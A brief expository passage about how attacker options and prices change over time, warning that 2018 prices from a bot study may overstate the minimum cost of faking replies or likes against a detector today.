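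The attacker's options and prices change over time too. The prices in the bot study date from 2018, and a defender who used them today would be assuming that nobody has since found a cheaper way to produce replies or likes. If a price has fallen, the old minimum attack cost may now be too high, even if the detector has not changed.
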